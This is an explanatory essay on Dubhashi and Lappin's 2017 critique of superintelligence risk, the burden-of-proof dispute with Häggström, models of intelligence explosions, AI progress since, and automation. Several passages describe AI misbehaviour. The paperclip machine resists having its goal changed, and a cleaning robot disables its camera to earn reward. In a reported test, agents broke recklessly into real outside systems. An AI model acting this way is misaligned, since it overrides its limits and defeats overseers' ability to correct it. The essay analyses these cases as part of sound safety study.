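# "AI Dangers: Imagined and Real": Dubhashi and Lappin's critique of superintelligence risk

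## What the 2017 article argues

*AI Dangers: Imagined and Real* is a three-page opinion article by the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin, published in February 2017 in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The imagined danger is superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive domain and that some writers fear could wipe out humanity. The real danger is automation, which Dubhashi and Lappin expect to destroy a large share of jobs and widen the gap between those who own AI systems and everyone else. They argue that the case for fearing superintelligence shows little more than that a catastrophe is conceivable, while automation is already taking jobs and governments have no plausible plan for the consequences.

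### Authors and occasion

Dubhashi was a professor of computer science at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, and Lappin was a professor at the University of Gothenburg. Lappin directed a research centre there on linguistic theory and probability from 2015 to 2023, according to King's College London's page on him. He had earlier headed a group in London that worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The two authors' background matters because one of their complaints is that prominent writers on AI risk take little notice of current AI technology.

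Dubhashi and Lappin begin with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, released it on 11 January 2015, a week after holding a conference in Puerto Rico that dozens of the signers attended, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported. The letter is mild. Its signers ask for research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, and their central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mention neither superintelligence nor extinction. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) spelled out the programme in a longer companion document of the same title. They start with the economy, asking which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what governments should do about it. Only in the second half do they turn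 to systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

The letter drew wide coverage, including reports by the BBC, CNBC, The Independent and The Telegraph (Galef 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Dubhashi and Lappin complain that the media "grossly distorted and hyped" the letter into doomsday scenarios, though they cite no particular report. They do not object to the letter itself. Its signatories include five researchers whose work they rely on (Murray Shanahan, Erik Brynjolfsson, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton) and Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*.

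Dubhashi and Lappin criticize two books. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the future of AI and the risks it "may pose to human civilization", as Brundage (2015) put it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the mathematician Olle Häggström, a colleague in Gothenburg, also covered climate engineering, human enhancement and nanotechnology, as the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg notes in a review. Häggström (2016) introduced the book's theme in *Let us not run blindfolded into the minefield of future technologies* by disputing the common belief that more progress in science and technology is always better. The printed article first refers to him only as "a mathematician", and an incorrect reference number points to John Markoff's book about robots instead of his.

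Dubhashi and Lappin had already made their case in May 2016, in a joint seminar in Gothenburg under the same title. Häggström recalls on his blog that they surprised him by spending large parts of it attacking his book and Bostrom's. As he understood them, they agreed with him that matter could in principle be arranged into something far more intelligent than a human brain. They disagreed about whether human technology might achieve this within a century or so. Häggström responded on that point in the month the article appeared, accusing Dubhashi and Lappin of putting the whole burden of proof on the other side.

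### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the paperclip machine

Long before his book, Bostrom defined a superintelligence in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, does not meet this definition because it was good only at chess.

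The usual account of how such a machine might arise goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a more capable successor, which could do the same, and ability would rise very fast. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The technological singularity is the supposed point at which AI passes human general intelligence and the explosion follows. Bostrom thought going from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

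Bostrom's best-known explanation of why superintelligence could be dangerous is a thought experiment. Engineers give a superintelligent machine a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. Making more paperclips takes more metal, energy and space, so acquiring these resources becomes an instrumental goal, one that the machine pursues because it helps to reach another. Keeping the original goal intact becomes instrumental too. If the engineers gave the machine a different goal, fewer paperclips would result, so a machine that chooses its actions by their effect on paperclip output would act to prevent the change. In Bostrom's version, the machine ends by turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and it comes from a careless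 instruction and great competence, without malice.

Dubhashi and Lappin change the story slightly. Bostrom's machine is superintelligent from the outset, whereas theirs starts as a narrow paperclip maker, keeps getting better at that one task, and only "eventually" adopts the goal of using all resources, including people. Their version therefore includes a transition from narrow tool to general intellect, which they go on to dispute.

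### The argument in seven steps

The article has no numbered premises, but its reasoning falls into this order.

1. Moore's Law concerns hardware. The futurist Ray Kurzweil treats superintelligence as inevitable because the power of computer chips has grown exponentially (the regularity that goes by the name of Moore's Law), and he expects AI to grow along with it. Dubhashi and Lappin reply that the law describes processing speed and that carrying it over to AI is a misplaced analogy. The growth in chips will in any case run up against space, time and the laws of physics.

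2. Deep learning is not on a path to general intelligence. The method consists in training many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, and Dubhashi and Lappin grant that it brought dramatic gains in recognising speech and images. Almost all of those gains, however, came from supervised learning, in which every training example arrives with the right answer attached, and most of the world's data has no such labels. The successes lay in narrow tasks, not in ones that need complex reasoning. Progress came in irregular, often unexpected spurts and was not exponential "in any meaningful sense". Nor did any of the algorithms improve itself in the loop that Good's argument requires. For support they turn to leaders of the field: Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had written in 2015 that major progress would come from systems that join the learning of representations to complex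 reasoning. Dubhashi and Lappin describe general AI as a challenge still wide open.

3. A map of a brain is not a mind. Another proposed route is whole brain emulation, which means recording the brain's wiring, its connectome, and running a model of it on a computer. Even a complete wiring diagram, they argue, would not guarantee that a model built from it reproduces human thought. Researchers had essentially finished the connectome of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about how its simple brain works. The Human Brain Project, a billion-euro undertaking with European Commission funding, ran aground when many leading neuroscientists revolted against its basic assumptions. Engineers seldom imitate the brain anyway, just as they build jets and not machines that fly like birds.

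4. Reinforcement learning, the method closest to the paperclip machine, was still primitive. In this approach a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. Setting the reward equal to the number of paperclips gives a fair model of Bostrom's machine, and Dubhashi and Lappin say as much. They also acknowledge what Google DeepMind had done by combining the method with deep learning: one program learned Atari video games, another beat a champion at the board game Go. But they report Shanahan, whose 2015 book surveys possible routes to the singularity, and DeepMind's own scientists as agreeing that for more complex tasks the approach was in "a thoroughly primitive state".

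5. The case for existential risk therefore rests, in much if not all of its substance, on "mere logical possibility". Superintelligent agents could evolve, and no contradiction follows from supposing that they will. The same is true of countless other threats. As for likelihood, Dubhashi and Lappin concede that a meaningful estimate is hard to compute. They nevertheless judge the probability "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and add that most researchers at the forefront of AI agree.

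6. Responding to a threat takes an estimate of the risk and an understanding of the mechanism behind it. Dubhashi and Lappin believe that science supplies both for climate change and for CRISPR gene editing, which they also count as existential threats, well enough to support credible and even quantitative assessments. For superintelligence it supplies neither. They do not dismiss safety research as such. They praise *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, for grounding its concerns in actual machine learning and for opening a discussion of practical remedies.

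7. Automation is the danger that calls for action now. Drawing on books by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee and by Martin Ford, they argue that AI is taking over a significant number of jobs and has begun to threaten educated professionals, from accountants to medical and legal consultants; they cite estimates of up to half of all jobs in some Western economies over a few decades. The profits will go to those who design, build, market and own the systems. To the objection that new technologies have always created new work, as factories did for farm labourers, they answer that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through every part of the economy and leaves no refuge. Teams of people and machines may help for a while but will not solve the problem. The result is "a major crisis of public policy", which government planners, computer scientists and industry must address together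 if the social order is to hold.

Dubhashi and Lappin argue against superintelligence risk by elimination. They consider chip growth, deep learning, brain copying and reward-driven agents, and find that none of them leads to superintelligence from where the technology stood in 2016, which leaves it as only a logical possibility. They draw two conclusions from this. The weaker one, the logical-possibility objection, is that writers like Bostrom have shown that a catastrophe is conceivable but not that it is likely. The stronger one is that the probability is close to zero for the foreseeable future. The stronger conclusion does not follow from the weaker, since a reader can accept that the case for a danger is unproven without having any view on how improbable the danger is.

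Dubhashi and Lappin's argument also depends heavily on requiring an estimate of the risk and a mechanism for it before any response. Russell and colleagues, who were behind the open letter, argue that the probability of very capable AI need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research, just as a modest premium for home insurance makes sense although the house will probably not burn down. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an earlier viewpoint in the same magazine, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) put near-term problems first but still wanted computer scientists to study how people might lose control of AI, even if they judged that risk very small and remote. Dubhashi and Lappin do not discuss the insurance comparison.

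### What counts as real

A few months later, in *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, Dubhashi (2017) called the article's two dangers the technological singularity and the economic singularity. In the economic singularity, AI matches or beats people at specific tasks and so displaces a large share of jobs. This distinction explains how he and Lappin can think little of AI's prospects in one half of the article but expect so much of it in the other. Superintelligence would require a single system with general ability, whereas mass unemployment would require only a great many narrow systems, each good enough at one job. Dubhashi cites the Atari and Go programs as evidence that no task will be immune to automation, although he and Lappin describe the same programs in the article as a very long way from the paperclip machine.

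The only "real" dangers Dubhashi and Lappin discuss are lost jobs, unequal wealth and the social upheaval that might result. They do not mention biased algorithmic decisions, surveillance or disinformation, which later critics would place at the centre of AI's present harms. Others had already published broader lists. Russell and colleagues had raised privacy and the interpretation of surveillance footage, autonomous weapons, and the chance that economic losses would fall along lines of race, class and gender. Dietterich and Horvitz had named five risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, botched handovers between people and machines, and, last, the effects on jobs and wealth. Dubhashi and Lappin call for rational policies but propose none, whereas Russell and colleagues had at least suggested studying basic income, educational reform and changes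 to the tax system.

Bundy (2017), *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a companion piece in the same issue of the magazine, identifies a different danger, machines that are too dumb. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale that AI is climbing. He argues that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that AI systems are superb in one small area and useless outside it. People watch a program win at Go, assume it is clever in general, and trust such systems where they fail. For example, a diagnostic program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover, or a self-driving car might crash in a situation nobody anticipated. When a reader objected that his examples were too few, Bundy replied, in the exchange between Abramson and Bundy, that this was a danger "to humans, but not to humanity". He allows one exception,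 a dumb machine with the authority to launch weapons of mass destruction.

Bundy shares many of Dubhashi and Lappin's views, including their doubts about Moore's Law, their comparison with flight and their belief that general AI is possible in principle. He is less certain than they are about employment. He expects people to keep working to coordinate narrow systems and handle the cases those systems can't, but he leaves open whether this will give everyone a living income. He also says explicitly that worry over very smart machines "distracts us from the real and present threat". Dubhashi and Lappin never quite claim this in print. They present the remote danger alongside the near one and let the reader draw the conclusion, although Häggström remembers that at the seminar they treated the fear of superintelligence as a useless distraction.

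## The dispute over burden of proof

Häggström called his February 2017 blog post *Vulgopopperianism*, his word for a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. Popper had stressed that evidence can bear very unequally on two competing hypotheses. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Häggström defines a vulgopopperian as someone who sees such an inequality in any dispute, always in favor of the hypothesis he already prefers, and who assumes that hypothesis is true until somebody conclusively proves the other one. Häggström thought Dubhashi and Lappin had done this with superintelligence.

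### Two hypotheses about 2100

Both sides accepted that superintelligence is possible in principle, since evolution is most unlikely to have hit on the best possible arrangement of matter when it produced the human brain. Häggström put what remained in dispute as two hypotheses:

- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technological progress will not bring it within reach by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
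- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technological progress will bring it within reach by 2100 if nothing hampers that progress.

Häggström admits that the wording is loose and stipulates that exactly one of the two is true. Both concern what people could build, so H2 could be true even if nobody ever built such a machine, for instance because governments forbade it. H2 also leaves open whether the machine would be dangerous, so Bostrom would still have to argue much of his case even if someone proved H2.

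Häggström wants both hypotheses to carry the same burden of proof, since it isn't obvious in advance which is more plausible. He complains that Dubhashi and Lappin treated H1 like the claim about white swans, as something that only an actual superintelligent machine could refute. He also complains that they dismissed the evidence for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility", though Bostrom devotes several sections of his book to that evidence and Häggström devotes one section of his own. He recalls that at their seminar they rejected Kurzweil's proposal for whole brain emulation because of a single potential complication.

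To show what is wrong with this, Häggström invents an opponent, "O.V." (the other vulgopopperian), who dislikes H1 as much as Dubhashi and Lappin dislike H2. O.V. reasons that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be an obstacle, which might be a mathematical result showing that the only way to find a superintelligent design is blind search through an astronomically large space of programs. Until someone exhibits such an obstacle, O.V. accepts H2 and says the sceptics have shown only that H1 is logically possible. Häggström doesn't endorse O.V.'s position, which he considers exactly as arbitrary as Dubhashi and Lappin's.

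The charge of shifting the burden of proof only partly fits the printed article, because Dubhashi and Lappin give reasons for doubting each route to superintelligence. But O.V. identifies a real weakness in the logical-possibility objection. Anyone can make the same objection to the opposite view, and it doesn't answer even weak evidence that someone has offered.

### The black hole at CERN

A Facebook discussion the week before had prompted Häggström to write. In it, a third person asked Dubhashi whether he and Lappin had considered that H2 might be improbable but still likely enough to matter, given that humanity's survival could be at stake. By Häggström's account, Dubhashi replied sarcastically that they had also not allowed for a world-destroying black hole at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that houses the Large Hadron Collider.

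Häggström answered that the two cases differ crucially, because the physicists Giddings and Mangano had published strong arguments that a disaster at the collider is improbable, and nobody had published anything comparable about superintelligence. He said Dubhashi therefore had only "an intuitive hunch". This seems right. The collider is also a poor precedent for ignoring remote dangers, because other people can now stop worrying about it only because physicists analysed the risk.

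The discussion then turned to the harder question of whether one must compute the probability of every scenario, however crazy, before saying that other things are more pressing. Nobody can do that, so anyone with limited time has to screen out most conceivable disasters without a calculation, perhaps by asking whether there is a plausible mechanism and whether informed people have found reasons to take it seriously. This is a respectable defence of Dubhashi and Lappin's priorities. It supports the claim that job losses deserve attention first, but not the much bolder claim that the probability of a catastrophe is close to zero.

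The third person's question depends on expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, hypothetically, that superintelligence has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8 million deaths. If safety research could lower the chance to 0.09%, it would reduce the expected loss by 800,000 deaths, more than enough to justify a large research budget.

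The 0.1% probability is invented, so the calculation gives no reason to believe that the danger is serious. With a probability of one in a billion instead, the expected loss falls from 8 million deaths to 8. The 0.01-point reduction is invented too, and Dubhashi and Lappin doubt that anyone understands the technology well enough to know which research would achieve it. But when the possible loss is this large, calling its probability small does little to settle whether the danger is serious. Sceptics who put the probability nearer to one in a billion need a reason, as do worried people who put it nearer to one in a thousand.

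### Dubhashi's reply

Dubhashi gave a more considered answer in June 2017, in *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, a short paper for a conference in Gothenburg. Häggström was a keynote speaker there, and in the abstract of his talk, *Should apocalyptic AI scenarios be taken seriously?* (2017), he promised a "cool-headed and balanced evaluation" of the question.

Dubhashi accepts that H1 and H2 are symmetrical, but only in the sense that both are too vague to have a meaningful probability. He does not think one can give each a prior probability of 50%. He also thinks they differ in the evidence that could support them. Evidence for H2 would consist of scientific and technological advances, while evidence for H1 could be a proof of some fundamental limit. Other sceptics had looked for such a limit in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.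 Dubhashi finds their arguments unpersuasive, because similar reasoning would have ruled out self-driving cars, which had already covered thousands of miles. He knows of no convincing limit, but he maintains that the state of AI was "very far removed" from what H2 would require.

O.V. had demanded a proven obstacle, and Dubhashi concedes that he has none. His case against H2 therefore rests on how far existing AI is from superintelligence.

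Dubhashi is mistaken to read Häggström as giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. Who has to supply evidence is a separate question from how probable each hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a rare disease, neither should win by default, even if both agree that only one in a thousand patients with those symptoms has it. Häggström does invite the misreading when he writes that neither hypothesis is obviously more plausible, because people who can't rank two options often assign them equal odds. Dubhashi is right that doing so would be a mistake here. The year 2100 is arbitrary, so if ignorance justified a 50% probability that superintelligence will come within reach by then, it would justify 50% for 2200 as well. Together, these figures would imply that there is no chance of superintelligence first coming within reach in the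 century between.

The vagueness objection is a bigger problem for Dubhashi than for Häggström. In February, Dubhashi and Lappin judged the probability of the singularity "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". In June, Dubhashi held that no meaningful probability exists. As stated, these claims conflict. Someone who can't name an exact probability may still be confident that it is below one in a million, but that confidence is itself a judgement of probability and needs grounds. Vagueness can't provide those grounds, since it would equally prevent anyone from calling H1 likely. And H2 can't be hopelessly vague if Dubhashi can tell that the technology of 2017 was very far from it.

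The objection to Häggström's definition is fair. He describes superintelligent machines as vastly exceeding human capabilities in prediction, planning and optimisation across domains, but doesn't say how to measure this or how much counts as vast. Naming a set of tasks and a level of performance would fix this, so the objection doesn't refute H2.

Dubhashi and Lappin themselves deny that AI advances at a steady rate. If they are right, the distance between AI in 2017 and superintelligence is a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive. Even if superintelligence will be within reach in 2080, AI in 2017 might have looked much as it did, with narrow successes and no sign of a machine improving itself. The lack of such signs is good evidence against superintelligence by 2025, but much weaker evidence against superintelligence by 2100. Part of the dispute may therefore be about timescale.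 If "the foreseeable future" means twenty years, Dubhashi and Lappin's forecast and H2 can both be true.

The two men also talked past each other on this point in February. Dubhashi wrote on Facebook that arguments about self-improving systems show "a total lack of understanding of where AI currently is". Häggström replied that these arguments concern what might follow a breakthrough, possibly in the distant future, not current systems. A commenter on his blog answered that, in that case, recent progress in AI is irrelevant, since existing methods contain no mechanism that could lead to superintelligence. That is a fair challenge to anyone who cites each new success as a step towards superintelligence. But by the same reasoning, the shortcomings of existing methods would also be irrelevant to when a breakthrough might come.

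The March 2017 issue of *Communications of the ACM* included *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*, a letter about both February viewpoints. The letter writer noted that Bundy's piece and Dubhashi and Lappin's had both "relied heavily on the lack of direct relevance of Moore's Law". Dubhashi and Lappin's point about Moore's Law answers only Kurzweil's extrapolation from chips to AI. It does not count against the possibility of a breakthrough in methods, which need not depend on faster hardware.

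Dubhashi and Lappin's article drew few other direct replies. Myriam Abramson's letter, which opened her April exchange with Bundy, answered his companion piece, but one of its points also bears on Dubhashi and Lappin's remark that deep learning depends on labelled data. Abramson expected generative adversarial learning, in which two neural networks train against each other, to reduce that dependence and lead towards software that could improve itself.

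### A stronger sceptical argument

The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a fuller case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). For the sake of argument, he grants much of what Dubhashi and Lappin dispute, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He questions whether an intelligence explosion would then leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

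He first shows how much growth this takes. If machine intelligence rose by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty. The usual model of an intelligence explosion is faster than either because it uses hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

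Thorstad argues that such claims are extraordinary and require extraordinary evidence, so it isn't enough to show that the growth is physically possible or to offer a few considerations in its favor. This resembles the logical-possibility objection, but Thorstad gives a reason for putting the burden of proof on those who make the claims. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and he thinks these claims do because sustained growth at these rates is rare. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

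He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's Law between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put ever more money and labour into research, the productivity of which fell eighteenfold. If the same is true of AI research, each improvement will make the next one harder.

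Whether this prevents an explosion depends on the balance between two effects, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from a standard model in which AI capability, A, improves at a rate proportional to A raised to some power r. Growth is exponential when r is 1, slower than exponential when r is below 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1.

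Economists who study research use β to measure how quickly ideas become harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. They use λ to measure how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero. But if AI systems do the research, every gain in their efficiency also adds to the research workforce. The power r is then 1 + λ − β, so growth is explosive whenever λ is larger than β. For illustration, if λ is 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.2 and explosive growth, while a β of 0.9 gives r = 0.8 and no explosion. So Thorstad needs to show that ideas become harder to find faster than the growing workforce of AI researchers can make up for, not just that they become harder to find.

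Nobody has settled whether returns to AI software research are high enough for hyperbolic growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the most detailed study of these returns, by Erdil and colleagues, which found that they may be high enough but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Ord's results partly support both sides. He finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because the time for one round of improvement must shrink rapidly towards zero. If designing and testing a successor always took at least a month, infinitely many rounds could not fit into a finite time. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity at any finite date. And he does not think the eventual levelling off that Thorstad stresses counts against a hyperbolic model, since the model may have been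 right about the part that matters if capability first rises by many orders of magnitude. Ord adds that these models mostly measure the efficiency of AI, which is easier to define than its intelligence.

Philosophers have also replied to critics of the singularity hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but faces much less compelling objections. It offers evidence and a new mathematical model to support the strong growth assumptions that critics reject.

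Thorstad's argument is better than Dubhashi and Lappin's because it doesn't depend on what AI could do in a particular year. But it is also narrower, because it counts only against a sudden explosion, which H2 doesn't require. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in two decades, and Häggström allowed more than eight decades. A reader could accept everything Thorstad says about hyperbolic growth and still think H2 more likely than not.

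### Safety research both sides can accept

Both of Dubhashi's 2017 texts endorse safety research that starts from real machine learning. He and Lappin give the example of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Dario Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot to illustrate the problems that concern them. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal mentions only dirt, or switch off its camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The other problems are how to supervise a system when people can't check everything it does, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable in conditions that differ from its training.

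The robot with its camera off is a small-scale version of Bostrom's paperclip machine. In both cases, the designers specified a goal badly and the machine pursued it as specified. Dubhashi and Lappin do not dispute that this can happen, but they doubt that a machine with such a goal will become powerful enough to threaten humanity.

Dubhashi thinks working on today's systems is more fruitful than worrying about superintelligence. He quotes the biologist François Jacob, who said modern science began when people replaced general questions with more modest ones, which turned out to have increasingly general answers. Someone who believes H2 could agree and study reward and supervision in existing systems to prepare for more capable ones. The practical disagreement is then about problems that might first appear in machines more intelligent than their supervisors, because nobody could study those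 problems in advance on an existing system such as a cleaning robot.

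## What AI systems and labour markets have shown since

Most of what Dubhashi and Lappin wrote about AI technology was true at the time, but much of it stopped being true within a few years because researchers changed how they train AI systems. Their warning about jobs is harder to judge. Young people in some occupations find less work than they used to, but economists have found no mass unemployment caused by AI, and the warning covers decades that are far from over.

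### Learning without labels

The article's main technical complaint was that deep learning needed training examples labelled with the right answers. Self-supervised pretraining removed most of that need by using the next word in ordinary text as the label. A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. The program adjusts the network to make the penalty slightly smaller and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. Developers still use human ratings and hand-written examples in later stages of training, but in far smaller amounts.

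The change also produced models that can do many different tasks. DeepMind's Atari program of 2015 needed a separately trained network for each game. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a single network, GPT-3, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its instructions, without further training. Text on the internet includes translations, exam answers and computer code, so a network that predicts all of it well has to learn some of the skills involved.

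Reinforcement learning, which Dubhashi and Lappin called primitive for complex tasks, is now a standard training stage after pretraining. Developers often apply it to problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, including formal versions of many of the proofs that a computer can check step by step. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument. Even with such mistakes, this work takes the complex reasoning that Dubhashi and Lappin found missing.

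Dubhashi and Lappin were right to expect that engineers would advance AI without copying the brain. Neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but the advances in language models did not come from work of that kind.

### How fast AI has improved

In their discussion of Moore's Law, Dubhashi and Lappin were right that faster chips do not automatically produce better AI, but hardware has mattered more than they allowed. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. Loss was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation reduced it by about 11%. Companies also bought far more chips, so the computation used to train the largest models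 grew much faster than Moore's Law alone would have permitted.

Dubhashi and Lappin also described progress as coming in irregular spurts. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. These scores look more like a steady climb than a series of spurts, though particular abilities still arrive unevenly. The index has no natural unit, so it is less useful to ask whether the climb is exponential.

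The Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret. It gives AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. The best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects, but the top score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months.

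### AI's part in AI research

Dubhashi and Lappin said that no deep learning algorithm improved itself in the loop Good had described. This is still true of the complete loop, but AI systems now do much of the work within it.

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, because the mix of tasks changed over those months. Performance also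 varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up progress, rather than just completing tasks, comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI cautions that METR did not run a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

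People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. In Ord's model of an intelligence explosion, growth can become explosive because better AI also means a larger research workforce. But as long as progress has to wait for human judgement, adding AI workers speeds it up less than it does in the model.

### Evidence about risk

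Dubhashi and Lappin argued that AI was too immature for anyone to assess its risks credibly. By late 2026 researchers had actual misbehaviour to study. Several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems they attacked were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

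Such cases let researchers measure how often a model oversteps its limits and whether changes to its training or instructions help. They also resemble the paperclip story in that a competent system pursues an assigned task too single-mindedly and without malice. But they don't establish a risk of extinction. A model that breaks into a company's server is far less capable than one that could defeat every human attempt to stop it, and nobody can calculate the probability of the second kind of model from the frequency of the first.

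### Where "half of all jobs" came from

Dubhashi and Lappin cited "various reports" for their estimate that up to half of all jobs could disappear. The best known of these is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne put 47% of American employment at high risk. Dubhashi cites it in *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then scored occupations on nine things that were difficult for computers, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 judgements and these scores, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

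The figure is therefore the share of people who work in susceptible occupations. Frey and Osborne did not predict how many of them would lose their jobs, which also depends on wages, regulation, the cost of the machines and the new work that appears. The article's phrase "could be eliminated" obscures this difference.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but about three-quarters of those clerks worked in teams or face to face with others. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and found that on average 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Their institute, ZEW, gave the horizon as two decades in its press release,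 *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*. This lower estimate came out the year before Dubhashi and Lappin's article, so they could have mentioned it.

Neither number is a good guide now, because both rest on Frey and Osborne's 2013 judgements of what machines could do, which Arntz and colleagues reused. Frey and Osborne gave applications software developers about a 4% probability of automation, but economists now count programming among the occupations most exposed to AI. Frey and Osborne also found that occupations with higher pay and more education had lower risk. Dubhashi and Lappin's remark that automation threatened highly educated professionals has held up better than the study that supplied their headline figure.

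### What has happened to employment

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a 2025 study. Dubhashi and Lappin relied on Erik Brynjolfsson, among other economists. He and his colleagues used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models can help with or perform their tasks, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

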